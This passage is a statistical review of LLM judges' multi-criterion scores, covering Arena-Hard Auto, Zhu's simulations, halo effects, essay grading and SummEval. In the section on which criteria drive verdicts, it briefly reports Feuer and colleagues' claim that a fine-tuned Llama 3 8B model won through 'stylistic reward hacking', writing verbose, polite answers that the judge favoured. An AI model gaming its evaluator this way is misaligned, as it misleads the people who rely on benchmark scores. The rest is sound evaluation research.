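$$D_i = \frac{2\, \text{CLR}^{\text{norm}}_i\, \text{HTMT}^{\text{norm}}_i}{\text{CLR}^{\text{norm}}_i + \text{HTMT}^{\text{norm}}_i}$$

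The criterion's validity is the average of consistency and separation, reduced by the share $\phi_i$ of its scores that are missing. The index is the mean over all $k$ criteria:

$$\tilde{V}_i = (1 - \phi_i)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^{\text{norm}}_i + \tfrac{1}{2}D_i\right), \qquad R_{\text{psychometric}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde{V}_i$$

Because the last step averages consistency and separation, either can make up for a total lack of the other:

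| Criterion (no missing scores) | Alpha | CLR | Average HTMT | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent but not separate | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Separate but not very consistent | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Consistent and acceptably separate | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Any criterion with an alpha of at least 0.95, an average HTMT above 0.85 and no missing scores gets 0.5. On a benchmark of 500 questions, an alpha of 0.95 requires an average correlation of only 0.037 between questions. A judge whose five criteria had collapsed completely could therefore score 0.5 overall. An index meant to detect collapse should give this judge a score near 0, and multiplying consistency by separation would do so.

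The HTMT scale is strict even for values that pass the usual threshold. A value of 0.60 passes comfortably but scores only 0.29 out of 1. A full score requires an HTMT of 0, which would mean, for example, that a model's correctness was unrelated to its completeness.

Averaging a criterion's HTMT over the other criteria can also hide a duplicate. If completeness has an HTMT of 1.0 with correctness and 0.3 with each of the other three criteria, its average is 0.475, well below the threshold. Reporting all ten pairs separately would reveal the duplicate.

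### Does the "sensitivity" predict how much reruns vary?

Feuer and colleagues convert the index into a quantity in points on the judge's scale:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \sqrt{1 - R_{\text{psychometric}}} \times 4$$

The 4 is the distance from 1 to 5. An index of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 2.8 points. The paper takes this to mean that repeated runs of the benchmark can vary meaningfully.

The index does not show how much scores would change on a rerun, because every part of it comes from a single run. A judge with no randomness that copies one score into all five criteria could have a sensitivity of 2.8 points, yet a rerun would reproduce every score exactly. The reverse error is also possible, since alpha can exceed 0.95 on 500 questions even when individual scores are mostly noise.

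The formula resembles the standard error of measurement, which is a score's standard deviation times the square root of 1 minus its reliability. But it replaces the reliability with an index that mixes consistency with separation, and the standard deviation with the range of the scale, which is always larger. Measuring how much scores vary between reruns requires running the judge again, as Yorke did.

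### Zhu's objection to internal consistency

Zhu raised a more general problem in September 2026. When one judge scores one set of answers with one prompt, measures of internal consistency depend on both the answers and the judge, and no calculation on those scores can separate their effects.

To show this, Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so Zhu knew the correct verdicts in advance. Zhu replaced many of the missing statements with false or irrelevant sentences on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each statement. It gave a complete set of readable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

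Zhu measured internal consistency with KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j} p_j(1 - p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of statements, $p_j$ is the share of answers marked as containing statement $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. A perfect judge would also have received 0.52, so this mediocre figure does not show that the judge was unreliable.

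The near-identical values are partly a coincidence. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The real judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which made its verdicts look more consistent and brought KR-20 back up. With only 13 questions left in the data, the difference also has a margin of error of about ±0.07.

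The simulations are more convincing. Zhu separately varied the judge's error rate and how much the answers differ in the share of statements they contain. The spread in expected shares ran from 0, where every answer has the same expected share, to 0.8, where expected shares range from 10% to 90%.

| Spread of answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
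| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.068 | −0.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 | 0.168 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 | 0.266 |

The 4.72% column contains the rise from 0.01 to 0.68 mentioned earlier. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate can have almost the same KR-20 (0.451 and 0.457) if the second scores more varied answers. Campbell and Fiske had already warned that a narrow sample lowers reliabilities and correlations.

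Zhu criticizes Feuer and colleagues only mildly and doesn't accuse them of reading alpha as a measure of the judge alone. They compared alpha across four judges on the same benchmark, which removes the influence of the answers from the comparison. But the judge with the higher alpha isn't necessarily more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

The objection applies more strongly to their index, which scores alpha on a fixed scale from 0.70 to 0.95. Where a judge falls on that scale depends partly on which models the benchmark compares. HTMT and the correlation matrix have a similar weakness because they also come from one judge's scores on one set of answers. Even an error-free judge might have an HTMT above 0.85.

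### What Zhu recommends reporting

Zhu makes the same argument against two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions. The dependability index $\Phi(\lambda)$ compares how far true and observed scores lie from a pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a decision would match one based on a much longer checklist. At four pass marks, the judge made the right decision 90% to 96% of the time, but $\Phi(\lambda)$ was only 0.52 to 0.74. Even for the error-free verdicts, $\Phi(\lambda)$ was 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85.

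Zhu proposes four lines for any report on a judge:

1. Beside every reliability figure, describe the answers: the number of checklist statements, answers and questions, the standard deviation of the correct total scores, and the average correlation between statements.
2. Give each coefficient's value on the correct verdicts next to its value on the judge's.
3. Label $\Phi(\lambda)$ as a dependability coefficient and don't compare it with an accuracy.
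4. Report how often the judge accepts a missing statement and rejects a present one, overall and for each line of the checklist, with margins of error that allow for answers to the same question being related.

Only the last line describes the judge directly, and it is the most useful. Zhu's judge was too lenient: it accepted 10.4% of missing statements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team would know which items to rewrite.

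Lines 2 and 4 need correct verdicts, which open-ended benchmarks such as Arena-Hard Auto don't have. Their designers would have to collect human scores on each criterion for at least a sample of answers. Researchers could also calculate HTMT and the correlation matrix on these human scores and compare the results with those from the LLM judge's scores.

Without such labels, Zhu suggests scoring the same answers with several paraphrases of the judge's instructions and measuring how much the scores depend on the wording. Three paraphrases are too few for a reliable estimate. In 200 simulated studies, the estimated variance due to wording averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183. The method can't detect a mistake that the judge makes under every wording.

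Zhu tested only one judge, on a task closer to spotting sentences than to assessing quality, so the error rates may not carry over to other judges or tasks. The main argument follows from the design of the measurement and doesn't depend on these rates. When a single judge scores with a single prompt, there is nothing to compare the judge with.

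## Do the five criteria scored on Arena-Hard Auto collapse into one?

In 2024, Feuer and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores for correctness, completeness and style on Arena-Hard Auto rose and fell together, but its conciseness and safety scores did not. In 2025, they reported rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria on the same benchmark and concluded that judges can't meaningfully distinguish the criteria. The 2024 result describes single judgments, but the 2025 correlations probably describe models' average scores, which can correlate almost perfectly even when a judge separates the criteria well on each answer.

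### The factor analysis of 12,000 judgments

For the 2024 analysis, Feuer and colleagues collected 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, converted the labels to numbers from 1 to 5, and left out the overall verdict. They kept the three latent factors with eigenvalues above 0.75, a lower cutoff than the usual 1. They then rotated the axes so each criterion would have few large loadings, and named the factors Quality, Accuracy and Brevity.

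| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 92.8% |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 86.6% |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 36.9% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4.1% |

Together, the three factors explain an average of 64% of the variance, ranging from nearly all of it in correctness to almost none in safety.

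Three factors are also more than five scores can support. Many other sets of loadings would fit equally well, so the distinction between Quality and Accuracy means little. Only safety has its largest loading on Accuracy, and that loading is just 0.18. The 99.5% for correctness also suggests too many factors, because a model with too many often leaves one score with almost no variance of its own.

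The correlations between criteria don't depend on which set of loadings one picks. Multiplying two criteria's loadings on each factor and adding up the products gives these values:

| | Correctness | Completeness | Style | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.85 | | | |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.90 | | |
| Conciseness | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.29 | |
| Safety | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

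The correlations in the table are probably very close to the real ones, because they nearly reproduce another published number. Feuer and colleagues ran Bartlett's test of whether all the correlations could be zero and got a statistic of 39,502. The statistic depends only on the correlations, the number of criteria and the number of observations. With 12,000 observations, the correlations in the table give about 39,400. The match also confirms that each observation was a single judgment, not a model's average.

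These correlations have eigenvalues of about 2.8, 1.0 and 0.9, followed by two small ones. The usual cut-off of 1 would clearly keep one factor, with the second on the borderline. A single factor wouldn't mean that all five criteria had collapsed into one, because a latent factor has to be shared by several scores, so a criterion unrelated to the others can't form its own factor. Here, three criteria share a factor and the other two vary mostly independently.

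Even the three criteria that overlap aren't identical. Correctness and style scores have a correlation of 0.81. If the scores followed a bell curve centred on a tie, these two criteria would favour different answers in about one comparison in five. Measurement error may have lowered the correlation, but GPT-4o gave all its scores in one response, which may have raised it.

The low correlations for safety are weak evidence that GPT-4o judges safety well. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, probably because few of the benchmark's prompts involve danger. A judge that scores almost every comparison as a tie on safety will produce low correlations whether or not it can assess safety accurately.

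### Which criteria drive the overall verdict?

Feuer and colleagues also compared models' criterion scores with their overall scores for four judges: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the average correlations.

| Criterion | Rank correlation with overall score | Pearson correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 | 0.96 |
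| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 | 0.11 |

They conclude that judges given several criteria without weights favour style and completeness and nearly ignore some of the others. They use this to explain why the benchmark ranked a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model above GPT-4. They think the smaller model had learned to write verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers, and they call this "stylistic reward hacking".

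The correlation of 0.999 means that style scores leave only about 0.2% of the variance in models' overall scores unexplained, so no other criterion can add much. But it doesn't show that style caused the verdicts. The style score may instead reflect the judge's overall assessment of the answer. The prompt also lists style last, so the judge normally writes that label shortly before the verdict, which could strengthen the correlation. Shuffling the criteria would test whether order has this effect, but Feuer and colleagues don't report trying it.

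The experiments that altered the answers themselves are better evidence about weighting. A sarcastic tone lowered scores far more than a factual error did. Another experiment suggests that conciseness sometimes affects judges' scores. Adding references to a model's answers to make them look more credible lowered its score by 48% to 49%, and GPT-4o-mini's explanations often listed the "unnecessary" citations as the reason.

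### The overlap reported in 2025

The correlations above 0.93 come from setting 1, which uses the V1 models. Feuer and colleagues averaged the correlation matrices of their four judges. They report that Cronbach's alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style with every judge, and that these criteria showed a "moderate" ability to discriminate. This verdict is milder than collapse, and they suggest that the benchmark may be suitable for judging these three qualities even though judges often confuse them.

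Safety did worse. Its alpha was lower for some judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's missing safety scores (33.1%) lowered its validity index.

Conciseness scored high on the validity index because it ranked models consistently and differed from the other criteria. Feuer and colleagues attribute the high score partly to judges ignoring conciseness in the overall verdict, but that can't be the direct reason, because the index doesn't include the overall verdict. A criterion can score high on the index and still have no influence on which model wins.

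### Single judgments or model averages?

Feuer and colleagues don't say whether they correlated individual judgments or model averages. They write that most of their analysis uses raw judge scores, but that could mean either the individual judgments or their averages before the Bradley–Terry step.

The size of the correlations suggests that they were computed from averages. Five criteria make ten pairs, and seven of them involve conciseness or safety. If "most pairs" exceed 0.93, at least three of those seven must too. In GPT-4o's single judgments, the same seven pairs had correlations between −0.29 and 0.18. The 2025 study used different judges, but it's hard to see why weaker judges' safety scores would track their correctness scores so closely, especially when one judge left a third of its safety scores blank. The 2025 values look much more like the 2024 correlations across models, where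 even safety had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the overall score.

Averaging over 500 prompts removes most of what distinguishes the criteria on individual answers. If 30% of the variance in both correctness and style comes from the same model ability and the rest is independent, the two scores correlate at 0.30 on single judgments, but at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70/500) ≈ 0.995 between model averages. With only 3% of the variance shared, the averages would still correlate at 0.94. A correlation above 0.93 between model averages can therefore occur even when a judge's criterion scores are almost unrelated on individual answers.

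Averaging brings correlations closer to the correlation between the models' true average levels, which can be low. In 2024, conciseness had a correlation of 0.11 with the overall score even after averaging. By contrast, safety's correlations with correctness, completeness and style were 0.14 to 0.18 in GPT-4o's single judgments, but its correlation with the overall score across models was 0.73. This comparison is rough because the second figure is an average for four judges, but the gap is large.

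If the 2025 correlations are between model averages, they also rest on very few data points. Set V1 has eleven models besides the baseline. With eleven models, a correlation of 0.93 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.98.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how much scores for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency overlap on individual summaries. It treated the scores on two criteria as if from two raters and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between them, so a high value means the scores are nearly interchangeable. The average alpha over all pairs of criteria was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. By this measure, the judges separated the criteria about as sharply as experts did.

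Krippendorff's alpha can exaggerate how separate the criteria are, because it also falls when one criterion gets higher scores than another. If three summaries score 1, 2 and 3 for coherence and 3, 4 and 5 for fluency, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but alpha is about −0.05. The result is therefore decent evidence that these judges don't give every criterion the same score, but weaker evidence that the scores move independently.

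The same paper also warns that the scores don't show which criteria a judge distinguishes internally. Even if the scores really collapsed into one factor, the judge might still be able to tell the criteria apart.

### The range of models

The choice of models also raises the correlations. Set V1 runs from the tiny OPT-125M to GPT-4. An answer from OPT-125M is likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written, so even a perfect judge would often give it low scores on all three criteria.

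Two criteria can have a high rank correlation across models of widely varying ability even if they have little to do with each other among models of similar ability. Suppose that of eleven models, two are very weak, seven are average and two are very strong. Every model beats all those in weaker groups on both correctness and style, but within each group the two rankings are unrelated. The expected rank correlation between correctness and style over all eleven models is still 0.74.

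Single judgments pooled across several models, including the 12,000 from 2024, have the same problem. Suppose differences between models affect correctness and style equally and account for 30% of the variance in each. The pooled correlation of 0.81 would then fall to (0.81 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 0.73, among answers from the same model. Researchers could measure this correlation directly by calculating it within each model and averaging the results. This would remove differences in overall ability between models, though some answers from the same model would still be better than others in every respect.

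The distilled DeepSeek model's unreadable responses may also add to the overlap, because each one counts as a tie on every criterion. When the baseline usually wins, these shared ties make the criteria look more alike.

### Scoring the criteria separately

The scores may also overlap because the judge writes them all in one response. Feuer and colleagues checked this with six settings in which the judge scores only one criterion, and the models' rankings stayed largely the same. These settings use the V1 models and test each criterion with two baselines, GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-Turbo.

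If the correlations above 0.93 are between model averages, the stable rankings are reasonable evidence that joint scoring didn't create those correlations. When the models rank much as they did before on both correctness and style, the two rankings should also agree with each other about as well as before. But stable rankings can't show whether joint scoring makes the criteria more alike on individual answers.

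The data for a direct test should already exist, because three of the extra settings use the same models and baseline as setting 1. Researchers could correlate the separate correctness and style scores for the same answers, then compare the result with the correlation between the joint scores. A much lower correlation between the separate scores would suggest that the scores influence each other when the judge gives them together, although part of the difference could come from removing random variation that the joint scores share.

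Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that scoring criteria jointly adds some overlap between them. *Multi-Crit* used a joint prompt with the instruction to analyse each criterion "independently and exclusively", but GPT-4o still did worse with it than with separate calls. The instruction not to mix criteria in the five-criterion prompt may therefore do little to prevent overlap.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* provides a possible mechanism. While Qwen3-14B was analysing the second criterion, about 17% of its measured attention (the weight a model gives to each part of the earlier text when it writes the next word) went to its analysis of the first. Training with SARA reduced this to about 5%. These figures come from only ten test samples, and attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage changed the score. Interference can also push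 scores apart, as it did in the business ethics example.

### Are the two findings from 2025 compatible?

Feuer and colleagues report that the criteria are nearly interchangeable and that the criterion scores often explain little of the overall verdict. If the criteria were interchangeable within single judgments, it would barely matter which one the judge relied on, so changes in how the judge weights them could explain hardly any of the unexplained variance.

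Suppose every pair of criteria correlates at 0.93, all five have equal variance, and the judge bases each verdict on a single criterion, using each for a fifth of the prompts. The best formula predicts the verdict from the average of the five scores, and

$$R^2 = \frac{1 + 4 \times 0.93}{5} \approx 0.94$$

This extreme form of reweighting leaves 6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 26% to 90% for the judges in the study. Most of the judges' unexplained variance would have to come from other causes, such as coarse labels or missing verdicts.

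The two findings would be especially strange together for the DeepSeek model. No correlation can exceed 1, so an average of 0.93 over four judges requires at least 0.72 from each (4 × 0.93 − 3). With its reasoning off, the model would have to write five labels that mostly agree with one another and then a verdict that is barely related to any of them. A model that handles the format poorly could conceivably do this, but it would be odd because each word it writes depends on the words before it.

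The findings are easier to reconcile if the correlations are between model averages. The scores can then differ a good deal within single judgments, which allows the weights to change, even though the differences cancel out over 500 prompts.

With the correlations from GPT-4o's single judgments, the same rotating judge would have an R² of only 0.39, close to QwQ-32B's 0.39 to 0.40 without reasoning. QwQ-32B seems unlikely to work that way, because it would have to base two-fifths of its verdicts on conciseness or safety alone, yet conciseness matters little to models' overall scores and safety rarely differs between answers. Still, changing weights could explain anything from very little to most of the unexplained variance, depending on how the criteria correlate within single judgments. Feuer and colleagues could settle this by publishing the correlations between criteria in each judge's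 single judgments.

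## Is overlap between criteria the judge's error or a real feature of the answers?

On Arena-Hard Auto, GPT-4o's correctness and style scores correlate at about 0.81 on single judgments. Some of that correlation probably comes from the answers themselves, because a model that understands a problem can usually explain it well too. The rest may be halo, a term the psychologist Edward Thorndike introduced in 1920 to describe how people rate one another.

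A correlation doesn't show how much halo it contains. Suppose correctness and style each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of $\rho$, and the judge adds the same general impression, with variance $h$, to both scores. If that impression is unrelated to either quality, the two scores correlate at

$$r = \frac{\rho + h}{1 + h}$$

An observed correlation of 0.8 could come from a true correlation of 0.8 with no halo, 0.5 with $h = 1.5$, or 0 with $h = 4$.

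Agreement between raters doesn't rule out halo. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (2026) describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well but still showed halo. *Beyond reliability* (2024), which examines how widely each rater's scores for a single performance were spread, says there is no standard way to calculate halo. A narrow spread is a sign of halo only if the performance was actually uneven.

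Researchers have tried to separate halo effects from real correlation between criteria by comparing judges with human raters, by editing a text to change one quality, and by scoring models without a judge.

### Student essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay grading, gives the most detailed comparison with human raters. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

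The audit measures residual halo, which is the overlap that remains after a statistical model has removed each essay's overall quality. The model is

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ the $k$-th score level on competency $d$ in run $r$. $\theta_n$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha_j$ is the judge's severity, and the other terms adjust for the competency, the run and the score level. The residuals are the actual scores minus the model's predictions. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

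For example, suppose the model predicts 120 points for an essay's grammar and 120 for its argument, but the judge gives 160 for both, so both residuals are +40. If the judge is often too generous or too harsh on both competencies at once, its residual halo will be high.

This measure has two weaknesses. If all the judges overrate neatly presented essays on every competency, their shared halo inflates the model's estimate of those essays' quality. And if one judge correctly rates an essay higher than the others do, the model counts the difference as halo.

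Sunkavalli first compared the judges' halo on the Portuguese essays with that of trained human raters on two sets of ASAP essays. The judges averaged 0.264 and the humans 0.148. The difference exceeded the planned margin of 0.10 by only 0.016, and the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli then had eleven judges score the same ASAP essays on the same criteria as the humans, the humans showed the larger halo.

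| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays | 0.15–0.49 | 0.00–0.07 (set 7), 0.26 (set 8) |
| Same essays, set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge had more halo than the human rater with the most. But the humans' halo was 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when the judges were included, although the human scores hadn't changed.

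One likely reason is that the second model combined eleven judges with only two humans, so its estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflected the judges' consensus. A human who disagreed with that consensus about a whole essay would appear to have a halo, even if the human was right. Sunkavalli doesn't give this explanation, but warns that the measure depends heavily on how one fits the model, and considers the question unresolved. The audit therefore provides no good evidence that judges have more halo than trained raters, and only weak evidence that they have less.

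### Remedies from the essay audit

Sunkavalli also had six of the cheaper judges rescore 125 essays, with each competency in a separate call. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. The essays were the same, so their real qualities can't explain the drop. This is decent evidence that scoring criteria together creates some of the overlap, although part of the drop may come from random variation shared by scores in the same response. The test doesn't show whether the separate scores were more accurate.

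The other remedies address severity, which was a larger problem. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though all twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Severity doesn't cause overlap, because taking the same number of points off every essay leaves the correlations between criteria unchanged.

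Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average error lowered the typical error from 191 points to 160. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the correction cut the share of essays that wrongly failed a 600-point pass mark from 56% to 10%, but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. Averaging repeated runs made scores more stable, but they remained less accurate than human scores.

Severity also changes between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Sunkavalli estimates that rescoring the same 20 essays after an update would detect four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time.

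### News summaries

SummEval allows a simpler comparison, because experts, crowd workers and LLM judges all scored the same summaries on the same four criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* compares how much the criteria overlap for each group. A higher Krippendorff's alpha again means more overlap.

| Scores from | Average alpha between criteria | Average ignoring the sign |
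|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

If the experts are right, most of the overlap between criteria in the crowd workers' scores can't come from real qualities of the summaries. The crowd workers also barely agreed with the experts on coherence (0.02) or relevance (0.06). Both judges agree with the experts far more than the crowd workers do on every criterion except fluency.

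The judges separate the criteria about as sharply as the experts do, but they group them differently. The experts score coherence similarly to relevance (0.52) and consistency similarly to fluency (0.43). Gemma 3's closest pair is coherence and fluency (0.53), which the experts keep apart (−0.17). Its consistency and fluency scores have an alpha of −0.42. Qwen 3.5 separates consistency from the other three criteria, which are weakly related to one another.

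Some of this difference may come from how strictly the judges score fluency. The experts' median fluency score was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries, but the judges usually gave lower scores. The judges' rubric penalises formatting problems, and the summaries are all in lower case. Such differences in score level also lower alpha, so Gemma's alpha of −0.42 doesn't show that it treats fluency and consistency as opposites.

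The researchers also examined the judges' internal activations using sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they looked for features that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated highly than on those rated poorly, or the reverse. They found 42 to 87 such features per criterion in Gemma 3 and 44 to 75 in Qwen 3.5.

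They then split the summaries in half and repeated the search on each half. For Gemma 3, the two halves had 86% of their features in common when the criterion was the same and 62% when it was different. For Qwen 3.5, the figures were 83% and 40%. The activations therefore contain some information that is specific to each criterion. But some of the gap would probably appear even if the judge processed every criterion the same way, because the method selects features by how well they match the experts' ratings, and those ratings differ between criteria.

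In seven of eight cases, simple classifiers trained on these features agreed with the experts better than the judge's own scores did. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 on fluency, where alpha rose from −0.42 to 0.56. Much of that gain came from learning the experts' scale, since a classifier that used only Gemma's probabilities for each score reached 0.38. The remaining gap suggests that a judge's activations can contain distinctions missing from its scores, but these results don't show that the judge uses the features when scoring.

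### Damaging one quality at a time

Editing a text can reveal a leak between criteria that a correlation can't. Suppose a judge's fluency score equals the text's true fluency $F$ plus a share $\lambda$ of its accuracy $A$:

$$s_F = F + \lambda A$$

Among ordinary texts, the fluency score $s_F$ may correlate with accuracy because of the leak or because accurate writers are also fluent. But if someone lowers a text's accuracy by 2 points without changing its fluency, $s_F$ falls by $2\lambda$, which is zero if there is no leak, however closely fluency and accuracy are related in other texts.

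Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran this kind of test on 1,000 short texts, such as summaries and paraphrases. They used GPT-4 to make 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality. In one example, a summary says Brian considers other tablet brands better than Apple, and the edited version says he considers Apple the best. The new sentence is wrong but just as fluent. Human annotators checked a sample of the edits to establish which criteria each should affect.

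The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell after five of the edits. Non-contradiction means not contradicting the source, and non-hallucination means not adding anything the source doesn't support.

| Edit | Quality targeted | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting facts | Non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
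| Unsupported details | Non-hallucination | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Sentences reordered | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Sentence deleted | Informativeness | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Conflicting facts lowered the fluency score by about three-quarters as much as they lowered the non-contradiction score, although the annotators agreed that they shouldn't affect fluency. This is strong evidence that GPT-3.5's assessment of one criterion affects its score for another. Some drops are justified, though. Spelling mistakes should lower fluency because Hu and colleagues' definition of it includes grammar, and a summary that replaces true facts with false ones may deserve a lower score for informativeness.

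Leaks of this size could make unrelated qualities look almost identical. Conflicting facts lowered fluency by 0.76 points for every point of non-contradiction, and spelling mistakes lowered non-contradiction by 0.37 points for every point of fluency. If the two qualities were unrelated and had equal variance, and smaller flaws leaked in the same proportions, their scores would still correlate at

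$$\frac{0.76 + 0.37}{\sqrt{(1 + 0.76^2)(1 + 0.37^2)}} \approx 0.84$$

The same calculation for fluency and non-hallucination gives only about 0.27, so the amount of halo in a correlation may depend a lot on the two criteria being compared. These figures are rough because the edits are much cruder than most differences between real answers.

Hu and colleagues gave the judge one criterion at a time, so the leak between criteria doesn't depend on scoring several in one response. It also persisted when they left the criterion blank, which suggests that GPT-3.5 penalises contradictions and bad grammar by default. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage to the targeted quality but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained for evaluation, did worst on both.

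All three judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of these leaks may not carry over to current ones.

### Missing a change in the quality being judged

A judge that never changed its scores would pass every test for leaks, so these tests also need edits that should change the score, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They asked judges whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. Some edits made a claim go too far, for example by changing "some" to "all" or deleting "may". Others changed only the style, word order or formatting.

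Three annotators judged which edits changed what a claim asserts, and confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to do so. The test included only 96 of the 190 surface edits, partly because the annotators couldn't agree on whether padding a sentence or adding detail changes its meaning.

Chen and colleagues measure each judge's invariance, the share of surface edits that leave its verdict unchanged, and its responsiveness, the share of meaningful edits that change it. Across seven judges, invariance averaged 0.945 and responsiveness only 0.319. Responsiveness ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was about 45% for changes such as "some" to "all", but 21% for deleted hedges such as "may".

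The judges graded each claim on a scale, and invariance was high partly because the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept it at 0.90 or above. A different cut-off might raise responsiveness but lower invariance. A judge may also lower its grade after an edit without crossing the cut-off, which leaves its verdict unchanged. Even so, the judges changed their verdicts about six times as often after meaningful edits as after surface edits.

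The experiment covers a single quality, so it can't show whether a judge's view of one criterion affects its score on another. It does suggest that overlap could also arise when a score rarely responds to its own criterion. Most of the score's variation then has to come from something else, and the judge's general impression of the answer is an obvious candidate. GPT-3.5's coherence scores may be an example, since they fell by only 0.15 points when the sentences were in the wrong order but by 2.91 when the facts were wrong.

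### A general factor without a judge

Some of the overlap between scores is real, at least when the scores are averages for whole models. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 language models on 67 sets of creative tasks in six areas, including storytelling, humour and science. A factor analysis of the models' average scores in each area found one general factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. Some tasks are scored by LLM judges and others by fixed formulas, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each group.

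| Tasks | Datasets | Areas | Variance explained by one factor | Implied average correlation between areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67 | 6 | 81.5% | 0.78 |
| Scored by formula | 40 | 5 | 73.6% | 0.67 |
| Scored by LLM judges | 23 | 5 | 85.5% | 0.82 |

The last column assumes that every pair of areas correlates equally. Halo can't explain the correlation of 0.67 on formula-scored tasks, because no judge scored them. The higher value for judged tasks may include some halo, for instance if a judge gives a model higher scores in every area because of its style. But the difference could also arise because the two groups contain different tasks, or because the formula scores are noisier, which would lower their correlation.

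After Beaty and colleagues removed the part of each score that a reasoning test could predict, one factor still explained 76.8% of the variance, so the factor isn't just skill at that kind of reasoning.

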